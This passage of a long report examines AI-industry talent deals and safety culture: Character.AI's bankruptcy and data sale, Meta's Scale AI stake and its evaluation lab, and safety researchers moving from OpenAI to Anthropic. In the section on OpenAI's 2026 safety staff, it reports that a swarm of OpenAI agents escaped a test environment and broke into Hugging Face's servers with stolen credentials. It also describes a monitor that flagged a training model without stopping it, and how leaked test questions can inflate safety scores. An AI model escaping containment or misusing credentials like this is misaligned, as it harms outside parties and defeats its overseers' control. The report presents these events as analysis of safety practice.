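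The company had tried to save itself by using open-weight models and cheaper chips, which helped halve its computing bill, and by adding advertising in 2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. It also cut jobs, and many other employees quit because they doubted that it would survive. These later departures may have damaged its safety knowledge as much as Google's hiring did, because Google took researchers, while people who leave a shrinking company can come from any department, including the one that reviews reports of harm. Adams's figures do not break down the losses by department.

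### What happened to the users' data and the remaining staff

The bankruptcy again raised the question of the company's duties to its users. Character.AI held the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belonged to minors, according to figures from state attorneys general in Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). Many of these conversations were as private as a diary, and the company could sell them in bankruptcy to pay its creditors.

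Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any sale. Character.AI's draft contract for bidders included none of them, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. In mid-November, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition offered $10 million for the app and its data. The bidder was one day old when Character.AI chose its offer as the opening bid. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret until the judge insisted on a name, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Under this first contract, privacy promises to users would end when the sale closed, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. Forty-two attorneys general moved to block the sale.

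Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says the buyer will keep the platform running and maintain its safety and privacy standards. The new owner will receive adults' chats but no accounts or data belonging to users under 18. The states' objections may have helped secure that exclusion. The judge must still approve the sale, and a hearing is scheduled for December 7 and 8.

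In a separate part of the auction, Disney won a perpetual, non-exclusive license to some of Character.AI's technology, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. It had also said it would hire most of the company's workforce, according to Dupré. If it does, this will be Character.AI's second license-and-hire deal in just over two years. Smirks and Pangs would own the app and owe its users whatever duties the court imposes, while most of the people who know how to run the app would work for Disney.

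The two winning bids total about $52 million, or 2% of what Google paid in 2024. The gap fits the UK competition authority's view in the Inflection case that such technology loses its value without a team to develop it. But it does not measure what the founders were worth, because bankruptcy sales bring low prices and AI technology ages quickly.

### Did the deal leave the wrong company responsible?

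Critics of the deal can argue that it left the duty to protect users with the party least able to carry it out. Google had the money and the researchers, and had refused to release a similar chatbot on safety grounds. Character.AI had a lawyer as its temporary chief, depended on a young audience, and was losing millions of dollars every month. The parties could have set aside part of the $2.7 billion for age checks, moderation or claims by injured users, but none of the reported terms did so.

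Defenders of the deal can reply that the app was dangerous and unprofitable before Google hired anyone. They are right about the deaths, since both teenagers died while the founders ran the company. They are probably also right that the company was heading for bankruptcy. Character.AI raised $193 million in 2023, according to Garcia's complaint. At its average rate for 2024, it would have spent half that sum on computing alone in the seven months before the deal, so it would soon have needed new funding.

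The deal may have kept the company alive. It survived for 26 months afterwards. Adams called the loss of $8 million to $9 million a month in August 2026 an improvement, so the company must have used up more than $200 million over that time, and much of that most likely came from Google's payment. It is less certain that this helped users. The money paid for the protections of 2024 and 2025, but it also kept the app running for the 15 months before the company ended open-ended chat for teenagers. Had Character.AI run out of money in 2024, the app might have closed, or a less scrupulous owner might have bought it.

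The founders' departure may also have made some of the safety measures easier to adopt. The founders had left Google after it declined to release their chatbot, and they had not restricted teenagers' chats when they ran Character.AI. Their successors restricted those chats and lost part of their audience as a result. But the successors also faced lawsuits that the founders had not faced while in charge, and the lawsuits explain the timing of the measures better than the change of leadership does.

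The criticism is stronger when the deal is compared with an outright purchase, which would have given Google the app, its users and the lawsuits. Google could then have paid for better protection or shut the service down, and its caution over LaMDA suggests it might have done one or the other. But Google probably would not have agreed to a purchase, and the authorities would probably have fought one, because courts were finding at about that time that Google held illegal monopolies in online search and advertising technology. The license-and-hire deal let Google avoid both owning the app and fighting the authorities over a purchase.

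The deal therefore did not make Character.AI unsafe, and the evidence does not show that it became less safe after the researchers left. The deal changed who would pay to make it safer. Florida law, as the court applied it to Garcia's case, places a duty of care on those who create a foreseeable risk and are in a position to control it. Shazeer and De Freitas gave up that control in August 2024, and Google never took it on. Only the remaining company could change the app, and by October 2026 it could no longer afford to run the app.

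## Meta's 2025 hiring and its stake in Scale AI

In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepared training data for most of the leading AI developers, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. That summer Meta also made large offers to individual researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Apple. Scale ran a laboratory that tested AI models, including for safety, and several of its researchers followed Wang to Meta. Evaluating models had been the job of some of the people Meta hired, whereas in the earlier cases it is hard to tell how much safety work the people who moved had done.

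### What Meta bought

Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reports that the stake is non-voting and that the deal valued Scale at more than $29 billion. That was over twice its 2024 valuation of $13.8 billion. The money went to Scale's shareholders as a dividend, according to Newcomer's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang in the Driver's Seat With Meta Deal*.

Scale's chief financial officer, Dennis Cinelli, denied in CNBC's *Scale AI’s life after Meta deal has been rocky* (2025) that this was an acqui-hire or a licensing deal. His denial has some basis, because Meta took no license and left nearly all the staff in place. Wang brought about ten of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees with him, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026). But CNBC described the investment as primarily a way to hire Wang and a handful of his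 employees, so its purpose was close to that of a license-and-hire deal despite its different legal form.

Wang stayed on Scale's board, and by December 2026 he was its chairman as well as Meta's chief AI officer, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026). One person familiar with the terms told Newcomer that Meta would also transfer its voting rights to Wang, who had not previously controlled Scale. Scale said only that Meta had no voting power, which would be true whether or not Wang received those rights. If the source was right, Meta's head of AI gained control of a company that Meta's rivals paid to handle their data.

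### The offers to individual researchers

The poor reception of Llama 4, the model Meta released in April 2025, frustrated the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, according to *Meta taps top researchers from Google, Sesame for new AI lab* (The Star, 2025). He put Wang in charge of a new organization, Meta Superintelligence Labs. A year later, in *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), he and Wang discussed what the interviewer's summary calls a "complete talent reboot".

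The most reliable count of Meta's recruits comes from a memo Zuckerberg sent to staff at the end of June. It listed 11 recruits besides Wang and Nat Friedman, the former head of the software site GitHub, according to eWeek's *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division*. Journalists identified others from their sources and from LinkedIn profiles.

| Previous employer | Recruits | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7 | Zuckerberg's memo |
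| OpenAI, Zurich office | 3 | Press reports |
| OpenAI, July | 2 | Press reports |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | Zuckerberg's memo |
| Google DeepMind, from July | At least 10 | LinkedIn profiles |
| Apple, July | 2 | Press reports |
| Anthropic | 1 | Zuckerberg's memo |
| Sesame, a voice startup | 1 | Zuckerberg's memo |

These hires total at least 28 people, not counting those from Scale. OpenAI and DeepMind each lost about 12, a small share of their research staff, although the seniority of those who left matters more than their number. Shengjia Zhao, who had helped build the original ChatGPT, became the new lab's chief scientist (Fortune, 2025). The three Zurich hires look most like a raid on a single team, because they had set up that office together and left together.

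The pay is much less certain. Particle's *Meta Accelerates Superintelligence Effort With Fresh Hires, Scale AI Layoffs* cites reports of packages above $100 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered signing bonuses of that size, but Lucas Beyer, one of the Zurich three, publicly denied receiving one. The Next Web (2026) reports that Meta's offer to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, could have been worth billions, though Meta disputed the press account of it. Such figures usually include unvested shares and may depend on performance, so they are not comparable with a cash bonus.

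Field reports in *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* that, within the first summer, Meta had paused hiring for the lab and several recruits had left.

### How rivals responded

Altman said that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted Meta's offers, but Mark Chen, its chief research officer, wrote to staff that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something", and promised to review their pay. OpenAI paid special bonuses to many researchers and engineers in August. In December it dropped the vesting cliff for new employees. This reduces the financial risk of joining but also the cost of leaving early, so it was probably meant more to attract recruits than to keep staff.

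Altman, who was not a neutral observer, also predicted that Meta's approach would lead to "very deep cultural problems". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more specific version of the argument. He said Anthropic would not match Meta's offers to individuals because it would be unfair to pay one person many times more than an equally skilled colleague. Large unexplained differences in pay could plausibly damage trust and so make staff less willing to report problems. No published study has tested this at Meta or its rivals.

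According to The Next Web, DeepMind responded by enforcing non-compete clauses of six to twelve months on full salary. The press had already reported on these clauses in April 2025, so they cannot have been only a response to Meta. They slow the spread of commercial secrets, but they also leave safety researchers idle for up to a year in a field where tests go out of date in months. By the time another employer hires these researchers, their knowledge can be up to a year old.

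Tighter secrecy is harder to attribute to Meta's hiring, because DeepMind had reportedly begun delaying some of its papers for competitive reasons before the campaign started. The departures may have strengthened an existing tendency.

### Scale's customers and their secrets

AI developers need people to write example answers, rank a chatbot's replies and judge which ones are harmful. The developers then train the chatbot to produce more of what the raters preferred. Scale organized this work for OpenAI, Google, Meta and others, using many contractors and, increasingly, specialists with advanced degrees.

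Scale's work for AI developers showed it their weaknesses. According to Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*, customers gave Scale outputs from unreleased models, safety data, the criteria for scoring answers and their plans. If a developer asks for thousands of new examples of how to refuse questions about pathogens, Scale can guess that the developer's model still answers them.

Scale promised in *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* (Lennon and Levinson, 2025) that Meta would have no access to its internal systems or its customers' confidential data. It also said that Wang would take no part in daily operations and would withdraw from board matters that posed a conflict of interest. Jason Droege, the interim chief executive, said in Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal* (2025) that Meta would get no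 preferential access. These rules can protect files and future work, but they can't remove what Wang and his colleagues had already learned about how rival labs trained and tested their models. Confidentiality duties still covered that knowledge.

Within days of the deal, OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out its work with Scale. Its spokesperson said the phase-out had begun before the deal because OpenAI needed more specialized data, and that Scale supplied only a small part of its needs (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). The week before, OpenAI's finance chief had suggested that the company meant to keep using Scale. The deal may therefore have hastened the split but probably didn't start it.

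Google's case is stronger evidence of an effect. Sacra estimates that Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025 before pulling back. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that Google planned to leave, and press reports said that Elon Musk's xAI had also paused its work with Scale. Neither company confirmed the reports.

Cinelli insisted in November 2025 that Scale still worked with all the major labs, but Scale's website no longer listed OpenAI, Google or xAI as customers. Faisal (2026) says in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* that the team that refines models for the big labs serves OpenAI and Google. Some of the work may have continued or resumed, or the article may describe older relationships.

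Scale laid off 200 employees, about 14% of its staff, a month after the deal. It survived in much better shape than Character.AI, with revenue rising from $870 million in 2024 to just under $1 billion in 2025, according to Forbes. But like Inflection after its team left, it turned toward selling AI applications to businesses and governments. Its new chief executive, Francis deSouza, joined from Google's cloud business in August 2026. *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026) reported that Scale by then expected applications to overtake data work within 18 months. In early December 2026, Scale cut dozens of jobs from the team serving AI labs.

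Scale's stated mission also changed. Droege wrote in June 2025 that strengthening "human sovereignty", meaning that people keep control over AI, would remain central to the company. Three months later, in September, he replaced that mission with developing reliable AI for important decisions. A mission statement is weak evidence of how people work.

### The laboratory that tested everyone's models

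Scale set up its Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab (SEAL) in 2023. In May 2024 it began ranking models on private sets of questions, which developers could not train on. In its announcement, *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), Scale called itself a "third-party model evaluator" and promised neutrality. The first rankings covered 11 models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, according to *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests*. The questions tested coding, Spanish, following instructions and school mathematics, so the rankings measured ability more than safety. The lab's safety work grew later, and by February 2025 Scale was advertising tests approved by the US government's AI Safety Institute for use before a model's release.

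An evaluator needs independence because it must be free to publish bad results about a company that pays it or owns part of it. Developers must also trust it with unreleased models, or it can test only those already public. And it must keep its test questions secret from the developers whose models it scores.

The last of these can distort a safety score without anyone falsifying a result. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 50 of the 1,000 dangerous requests in a test, a failure rate of 5%. Its developer then learns 400 of the requests and trains the model to refuse them. The model still fails on 5% of the other 600, so it now has 30 failures on the whole test, a rate of 3%. The measured failure rate has fallen by 40%, although the model is no safer on requests the developer hasn't seen.

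People who had worked on SEAL's tests moved to Meta, though there is no evidence that anyone took the questions there. Meta hired at least six of Scale's researchers for its safety and evaluations team, according to Business Insider's *Meta raids Google DeepMind and Scale AI for its all-star superintelligence team*. Some of them may be among the ten or so who went with Alexandr Wang. Summer Yue, who had led SEAL, took charge of alignment research (trying to make AI systems act as their developers intend) at Meta's new lab. Two other former Scale researchers, Nathaniel Li and Zifan Wang, co-wrote the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (Menghini, Ney and colleagues, 2026) on the lab's first model.

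SEAL was never completely independent of the companies it ranked. Scale sold training data to several of them, and Meta had been a customer since 2019. These interests partly offset one another, because favoring one customer would have annoyed the others. After June 2025, Meta, one of the ranked companies, owned nearly half of Scale and employed its former chief executive.

Scale continued its SEAL rankings. Droege promised "unbiased leaderboards", and in December 2025 *Introducing the 2025 SEAL Models of the Year Awards* (Liu, 2025) announced prizes based on a year of results. Scale's head of research told Heath that the industry needed a trusted, independent authority on model performance, and he thought Scale could be that authority. One way to check the rankings for bias would be to compare how Meta's models ranked on SEAL's tests and on other organizations' tests, before and after the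 deal.

In March 2026 Scale folded SEAL into a broader group, according to *Introducing Scale Labs* (Liu, 2026). Risk and oversight remained among the group's five research areas, and it was adapting FORTRESS, one of SEAL's safety tests, for governments. But all four recent projects it highlighted dealt with how well AI agents write software or complete long tasks. This focus could reflect the loss of safety researchers, though it would also suit a company that now sells applications.

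OpenAI still recommended SWE-Bench Pro, one of Scale's coding tests, after phasing out Scale's data work. The two decisions are consistent because a developer can run a published test on its own computers without revealing anything, whereas a supplier of training data sees the developer's secrets. The deal seems to have hurt Scale most where customers had to trust it with confidential information, and testing models before release requires the same trust.

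### Openness at Meta

Meta had long been one of the most open companies in AI. Its research group FAIR, which Yann LeCun founded in 2013, published widely and shared its software. Meta also released its Llama models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

FAIR lost standing as the new lab grew. In October 2025 The Information reported that FAIR's papers had to pass an extra review before publication. Later that month Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI organization, including some at FAIR, but spared the group with many of the expensive new recruits. LeCun announced in November that he was leaving to found a startup. He had long doubted that language models alone would lead to human-level AI, so the new lab's direction was reason enough to leave. He also said later that Wang had no experience of how research is done.

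Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta kept the weights of Muse Spark private when it launched the model in April 2026. But in August it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a home computer with one graphics card, according to Insider Monkey's *Meta (META) Unveils Muse Glimmer as Open-Source AI Spending Debate Intensifies*.

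Meta's hiring and its greater secrecy probably both came from Zuckerberg's decision to compete directly with OpenAI and Google. The new leaders may also have made Meta more secretive, as Uber's nondisclosure agreements had made its robotics recruits more secretive, and the timing fits. But other factors could explain the change. Llama 4 had disappointed people before Wang arrived, rivals were already publishing less, and Meta was planning to spend so much on computing that giving away the results would have been hard to justify to shareholders.

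Keeping a model's weights private can help prevent misuse, because a company cannot withdraw weights once it has published them, and other people can train the safeguards away. But outside researchers can study an open model without asking permission. When Meta stopped releasing its strongest models, it gained control over misuse but removed one way for outsiders to check its safety claims themselves.

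### Safety at Meta before and after

When Wang arrived, Meta already had a safety policy, the Frontier AI Framework, which it had published in February 2025 as promised in Seoul. Its later documents are longer and cover more.

| | Before the hiring | After the hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risks covered | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| Safety reporting | Short passages in Llama 4's model card | Separate reports on Muse Spark and later models |
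| Weights of the strongest models | Published | Withheld |
| Grade in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index | D (July 2025) | D (December 2025) |

Meta called its new framework more rigorous than the old one in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new framework does extend the old one by adding loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, did not raise Meta's grade in its December assessment, but that was four months before Muse Spark and the new framework.

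The reports also contain unfavorable findings. Meta judged the risks of releasing Muse Spark in its Meta AI assistant acceptable, but in July 2026 it reported that the updated Muse Spark 1.1 reached Meta's "high risk" threshold before safeguards were applied, although not for loss of control (Meta, 2026). Meta released the model after concluding that several layers of protection had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". Nathaniel Li, the former Scale researcher, is the contact for that report.

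Meta also used PropensityBench, which tests whether a model under pressure will pick a dangerous tool when a safe one is available. Researchers at the University of Maryland and Scale developed it together, according to the university's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*. Both a Scale test and Scale's people therefore contributed to Meta's safety work. Of the cases so far, this is the clearest example of a company hiring safety knowledge and then using it on safety. The hiring also means that people who used to compare many companies' models now work for one of those companies.

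California law is another possible cause of the better reporting. Since January 2026, the state has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and to report on their tests when they release new models. Meta would have had to publish something like these documents even without the hiring, although the law does not account for how thorough they are or who wrote them.

Better reports also do not prove that the products are safer. Meta's framework covers only catastrophic risks, so it would not have covered the internal chatbot rules that Reuters exposed in August 2025, which had allowed romantic conversations with children. Those rules predated the new lab, so Wang's team did not create them.

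*How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), which Meta published on September 8, 2026, describes in detail the protections in the lab's own consumer product, an AI agent that acts on users' behalf. Less than three weeks later, Meta was strengthening its warnings to users because an outside researcher had found a flaw that put sensitive personal data at risk, according to *Meta bolsters Muse safety warnings following security vulnerability disclosure* (The News International, 2026). Llama 4 answered questions, whereas Muse can use people's accounts, so a flaw of this kind doesn't show that Meta had become more careless.

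Meta's safety team is part of the lab that builds its models, whereas INSAG-4 recommended an independent unit. The lab is under heavy pressure to deliver. Zuckerberg recalled on Cheeky Pint that Meta had committed $100 billion or more before seeing the models it was paying for. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Meta's finance chief warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Meta's published risk assessments have improved since it hired Scale's evaluators, but its models and products have changed too much to tell whether they are safer. The team will face a harder test when it finds a risk that its safeguards can't reduce and has to recommend against a launch.

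## Safety researchers who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic

Anthropic began in early 2021 with about ten people who had just left OpenAI. They started their own company, largely because of concerns about safety, rather than joining a richer employer, as the OpenAI researchers recruited by Meta did in 2025. More of OpenAI's safety researchers followed them to Anthropic in 2024. If a group can carry a safety culture from one organization to another, the effect should be visible at Anthropic, because these people moved partly for that purpose and the founders controlled the company.

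### Why the founders left

On December 29, 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with a few colleagues to start a project that would probably focus more on research than on products. Sam Altman wished them well and said he looked forward to working with them. By February 2021, the group included Amodei's sister Daniela, the policy director Jack Clark, and Chris Olah, who studied how neural networks work internally. It also included Tom Brown and others who had helped build GPT-3, OpenAI's most powerful language model at the time. OpenAI thus lost people who could make its models more capable and people who worried about the consequences, with some overlap between the two groups.

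The announcement did not mention a quarrel, but later reports did. According to Matuschak's *Anthropic AI*, the Financial Times cited two people in May 2021 who traced the split to differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. A Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima in 2026 describes the founders as concerned about safety but also fighting over power and credit. The Decoder reports that Amodei tried to limit the influence of Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, over the language models, and felt that colleagues had sidelined him, for instance by leaving him out of a meeting with Barack Obama. In June 2026, Amodei said that the market and public opinion would judge the two companies better than "any drama about why who left what" (Business Today, 2026).

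These mixed motives do not rule out safety as a cause. Researchers who think their managers are careless usually want more control over the work, so a power struggle can also be about safety. Money is a less likely motive. Anthropic's first funding round raised $124 million, about an eighth of what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, so the founders gave up resources when they left.

### The end of the Superalignment team

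In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had helped invent the technique that made chatbots useful. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, to be used over four years. That amount was fixed, so if OpenAI's capacity quadrupled, it would be only 5% of the total. Many people misremember the pledge as 20% of all OpenAI's computing power.

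Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for computing power. Altman replied to Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. OpenAI said it would integrate the team's work more deeply into its other research.

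Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, concluded that researchers who cared about safety would give up the best place in the world to work on it only if OpenAI had abandoned its commitment. He considered more innocent explanations but found them unconvincing. If OpenAI had simply decided that the work was unnecessary, he argued, Leike and Sutskever could have moved to equally prestigious jobs improving its models. OpenAI's leaders might also have come to think the risks were smaller, but he thought ten months was far too short to justify disbanding the team.

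However, Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks to continue the same research. Researchers who can continue their work at a rival may leave a laboratory that is only somewhat worse for safety work, so the resignations are weaker evidence than Salib thought. John Schulman, a co-founder who took over OpenAI's alignment research from Leike, also left for Anthropic that August. He said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and was not leaving because of a lack of support at OpenAI. He left Anthropic about six months later.

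Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI's governance team because he no longer trusted the company's leaders, estimated that the number of people there working on the safety of human-level AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. Fortune (2024) named eight who had left, including Schulman, and several of them went to Anthropic. Kokotajlo thought they had given up one by one, without coordinating, which would mean that Anthropic gained much of a team without raiding it.

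OpenAI could hire replacements, but new staff would not know why their predecessors had made particular choices. In 2019, OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages in case people misused it. In March 2025, Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, accused the company of "rewriting history" about that decision. He argued that a new company post favored releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune (2025). Amodei and Clark, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, had left four years earlier. Their absence may have made it easier to reinterpret the episode, but OpenAI still had someone who remembered it until Brundage left in late 2024.

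According to Leike, people left OpenAI because support for safety work had already weakened, whereas at Carnegie Mellon's robotics center, income fell after people left. The departures from OpenAI probably did not start that decline in support, but they may have made it worse.

### OpenAI's safety staff in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had used stolen credentials to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI's preparedness team was responsible for assessing whether its models could cause catastrophes and designing ways to prevent them. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded this team at the end of July, a few weeks after the escape. The company called the change streamlining before a stock market listing.

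OpenAI denied it. A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times had described much the same arrangement, with senior staff in existing teams each responsible for one subject, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI preparedness team*, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

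The dispute is therefore mostly about whether this arrangement still counts as a team. Specialists who work alongside the people building a model may notice problems sooner, but some risks span several specialties. If a model used its hacking skills to tamper with its own training, for example, somebody would need to understand both the hacking and the training. Jain may be able to combine what the specialists find, but the arrangement relies on her to do it. The preparedness team's head, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February, moved to studying the implications of self-improving AI, according to LobsterBlog's *The Guard Was the Ghost* (2026). OpenAI had thus recovered some expertise from its rival, but it narrowed that person's role within months.

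Around October 1, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The three published a letter on October 8 that differs sharply from OpenAI's account.

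OpenAI said an investigation had found a pattern of misconduct and violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It did not publish details. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her the access for recruiting, and that its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI models open to monitoring, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from the material he shared. All three denied leaking concerns to the press about the monitoring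 of OpenAI's Astra model.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the details. Even a justified firing can damage what Reason called a just culture if colleagues do not know what the offense was. The three wrote that current employees were now afraid to speak up, and that OpenAI might use the case to restrict outside auditors. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but OpenAI could use an anonymous survey to test whether employees are afraid, and could answer the claim about auditors by publishing what access METR keeps.

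### David Robinson's account of missing safeguards

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI around the same time and published an essay in The Atlantic on October 3. He had helped draft OpenAI's preparedness framework, its policy for assessing severe risks, and overseen the safety reports for 12 major model launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and then improves its protections. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as systems became more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

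His most specific example came after the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI had already strengthened its protections. A monitoring system raised an alarm about a model in training but did not shut it down. Someone stopped the training by hand two and a half hours later, according to the Chinese-language account in 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*. An alarm protects people only if it triggers a shutdown automatically or if somebody sees it and has the authority to act. Uber's test cars had also relied on an operator to step in.

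Robinson also wrote that in three and a half years he had not met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely, preventing nuclear meltdowns or protecting the financial system, and that staff were too rushed to consider major changes. He wanted AI companies to borrow methods from those industries, such as layers of protection that prevent one mistake from causing a disaster. He also wanted them, before building much stronger models, to develop ways of ensuring that models behave safely when nobody is watching. He expected the pressure for these changes to come from outside the companies.

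Anthropic's founders could not have taken this expertise with them, since they were AI researchers too. Robinson also mentioned in his essay that Anthropic had accidentally disabled some of its protections through a configuration error. His criticism is therefore partly about the whole industry, and moving researchers between laboratories would not fix the problems he describes.

OpenAI replied that it does pause training and hold back models when it needs to slow down. It also wrote in a 2026 policy post that "confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress". Robinson described himself as one of the company's longest-serving employees. That could reflect rapid hiring rather than many departures, but either way, few of his colleagues would have remembered how the company handled its earlier models.

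### What Anthropic's founders built

The founders brought research skills to Anthropic, where Olah continued studying the inner workings of neural networks. Amodei, Brown and Leike had co-written a 2017 paper on training AI with human preferences, an approach developers later used to make chatbots helpful and less harmful. But Anthropic created its best-known safety practice, a written scaling policy, in September 2023, nearly three years after the first group left OpenAI.

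The Responsible Scaling Policy consisted of if-then commitments. It named abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. If a model reached such a threshold, Anthropic had to apply stricter protections against misuse and theft of the model. The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if those protections are not ready.

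Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with making its staff treat safeguards as requirements for a launch. The company developed classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it activated the stricter protections in May 2025. The policy also made one officer responsible for compliance and gave staff an anonymous channel for reporting violations. These arrangements resemble the framework that INSAG-4 assigns to management, but they do not show whether employees use the channel or what happens when they do.

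Anthropic was the first company to publish a responsible scaling policy, and 11 others have followed with similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund). OpenAI published its first preparedness framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind published a similar one in May 2024. California, New York and the European Union later wrote rules that drew on these policies.

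Anthropic deserves some credit for the spread of safety policies among AI companies, but probably not all of it. METR had helped develop the idea. The British government asked companies for safety policies before the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and the Seoul commitments later added to the pressure. OpenAI was already working on severe risks when Anthropic published its policy. That policy gave other companies a model to copy, which probably sped up adoption and shaped what they wrote.

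### The dropped promise to pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the industry as a whole. Williams and Freund's analysis supports this comparison:

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If protections are not ready | Pause, with an exception if rivals go ahead | No promise to pause |
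| Current protections against weapons misuse | Required | Still required |
| Protection against theft by powerful states | A commitment for future models | A recommendation to the industry |
| AI that can automate research | An argument that Anthropic has made the risks acceptable | A similar argument, only recommended |
| Overall risk assessment | No regular report | A public report every three to six months |

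Anthropic gave three main reasons. Its tests could not clearly establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. Governments had become more interested in economic competition than in AI safety. One company might also be unable to provide the strongest protections alone. A report by the research institute RAND had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Semafor reported that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

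Williams and Freund at first criticized Anthropic for dropping its promise to pause, but came to prefer this to the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind if it had to pause. It could also have kept the promise but used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk. The exception originally covered only an extreme emergency, but the second version of the policy, in 2024, extended it to any case in which a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund thought dropping the promise openly was more honest than either alternative. They still thought it made the release of a dangerous model more likely, because a worrying risk report attracts less attention than a broken promise to pause.

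In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no laboratory's commitments were worth anything. Anthropic had let people believe those commitments were firmer than they were. Memorandum reports that Anthropic's head of safeguards research, Mrinank Sharma, had resigned earlier that month with a public warning about global risks. At about the same time, a researcher left OpenAI over its advertising plans, and the company disbanded another safety-related team, Mission Alignment. The resignations at both companies suggest that safety researchers who moved to Anthropic did not escape the pressures they had faced at OpenAI.

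### "Not a safe AI company"

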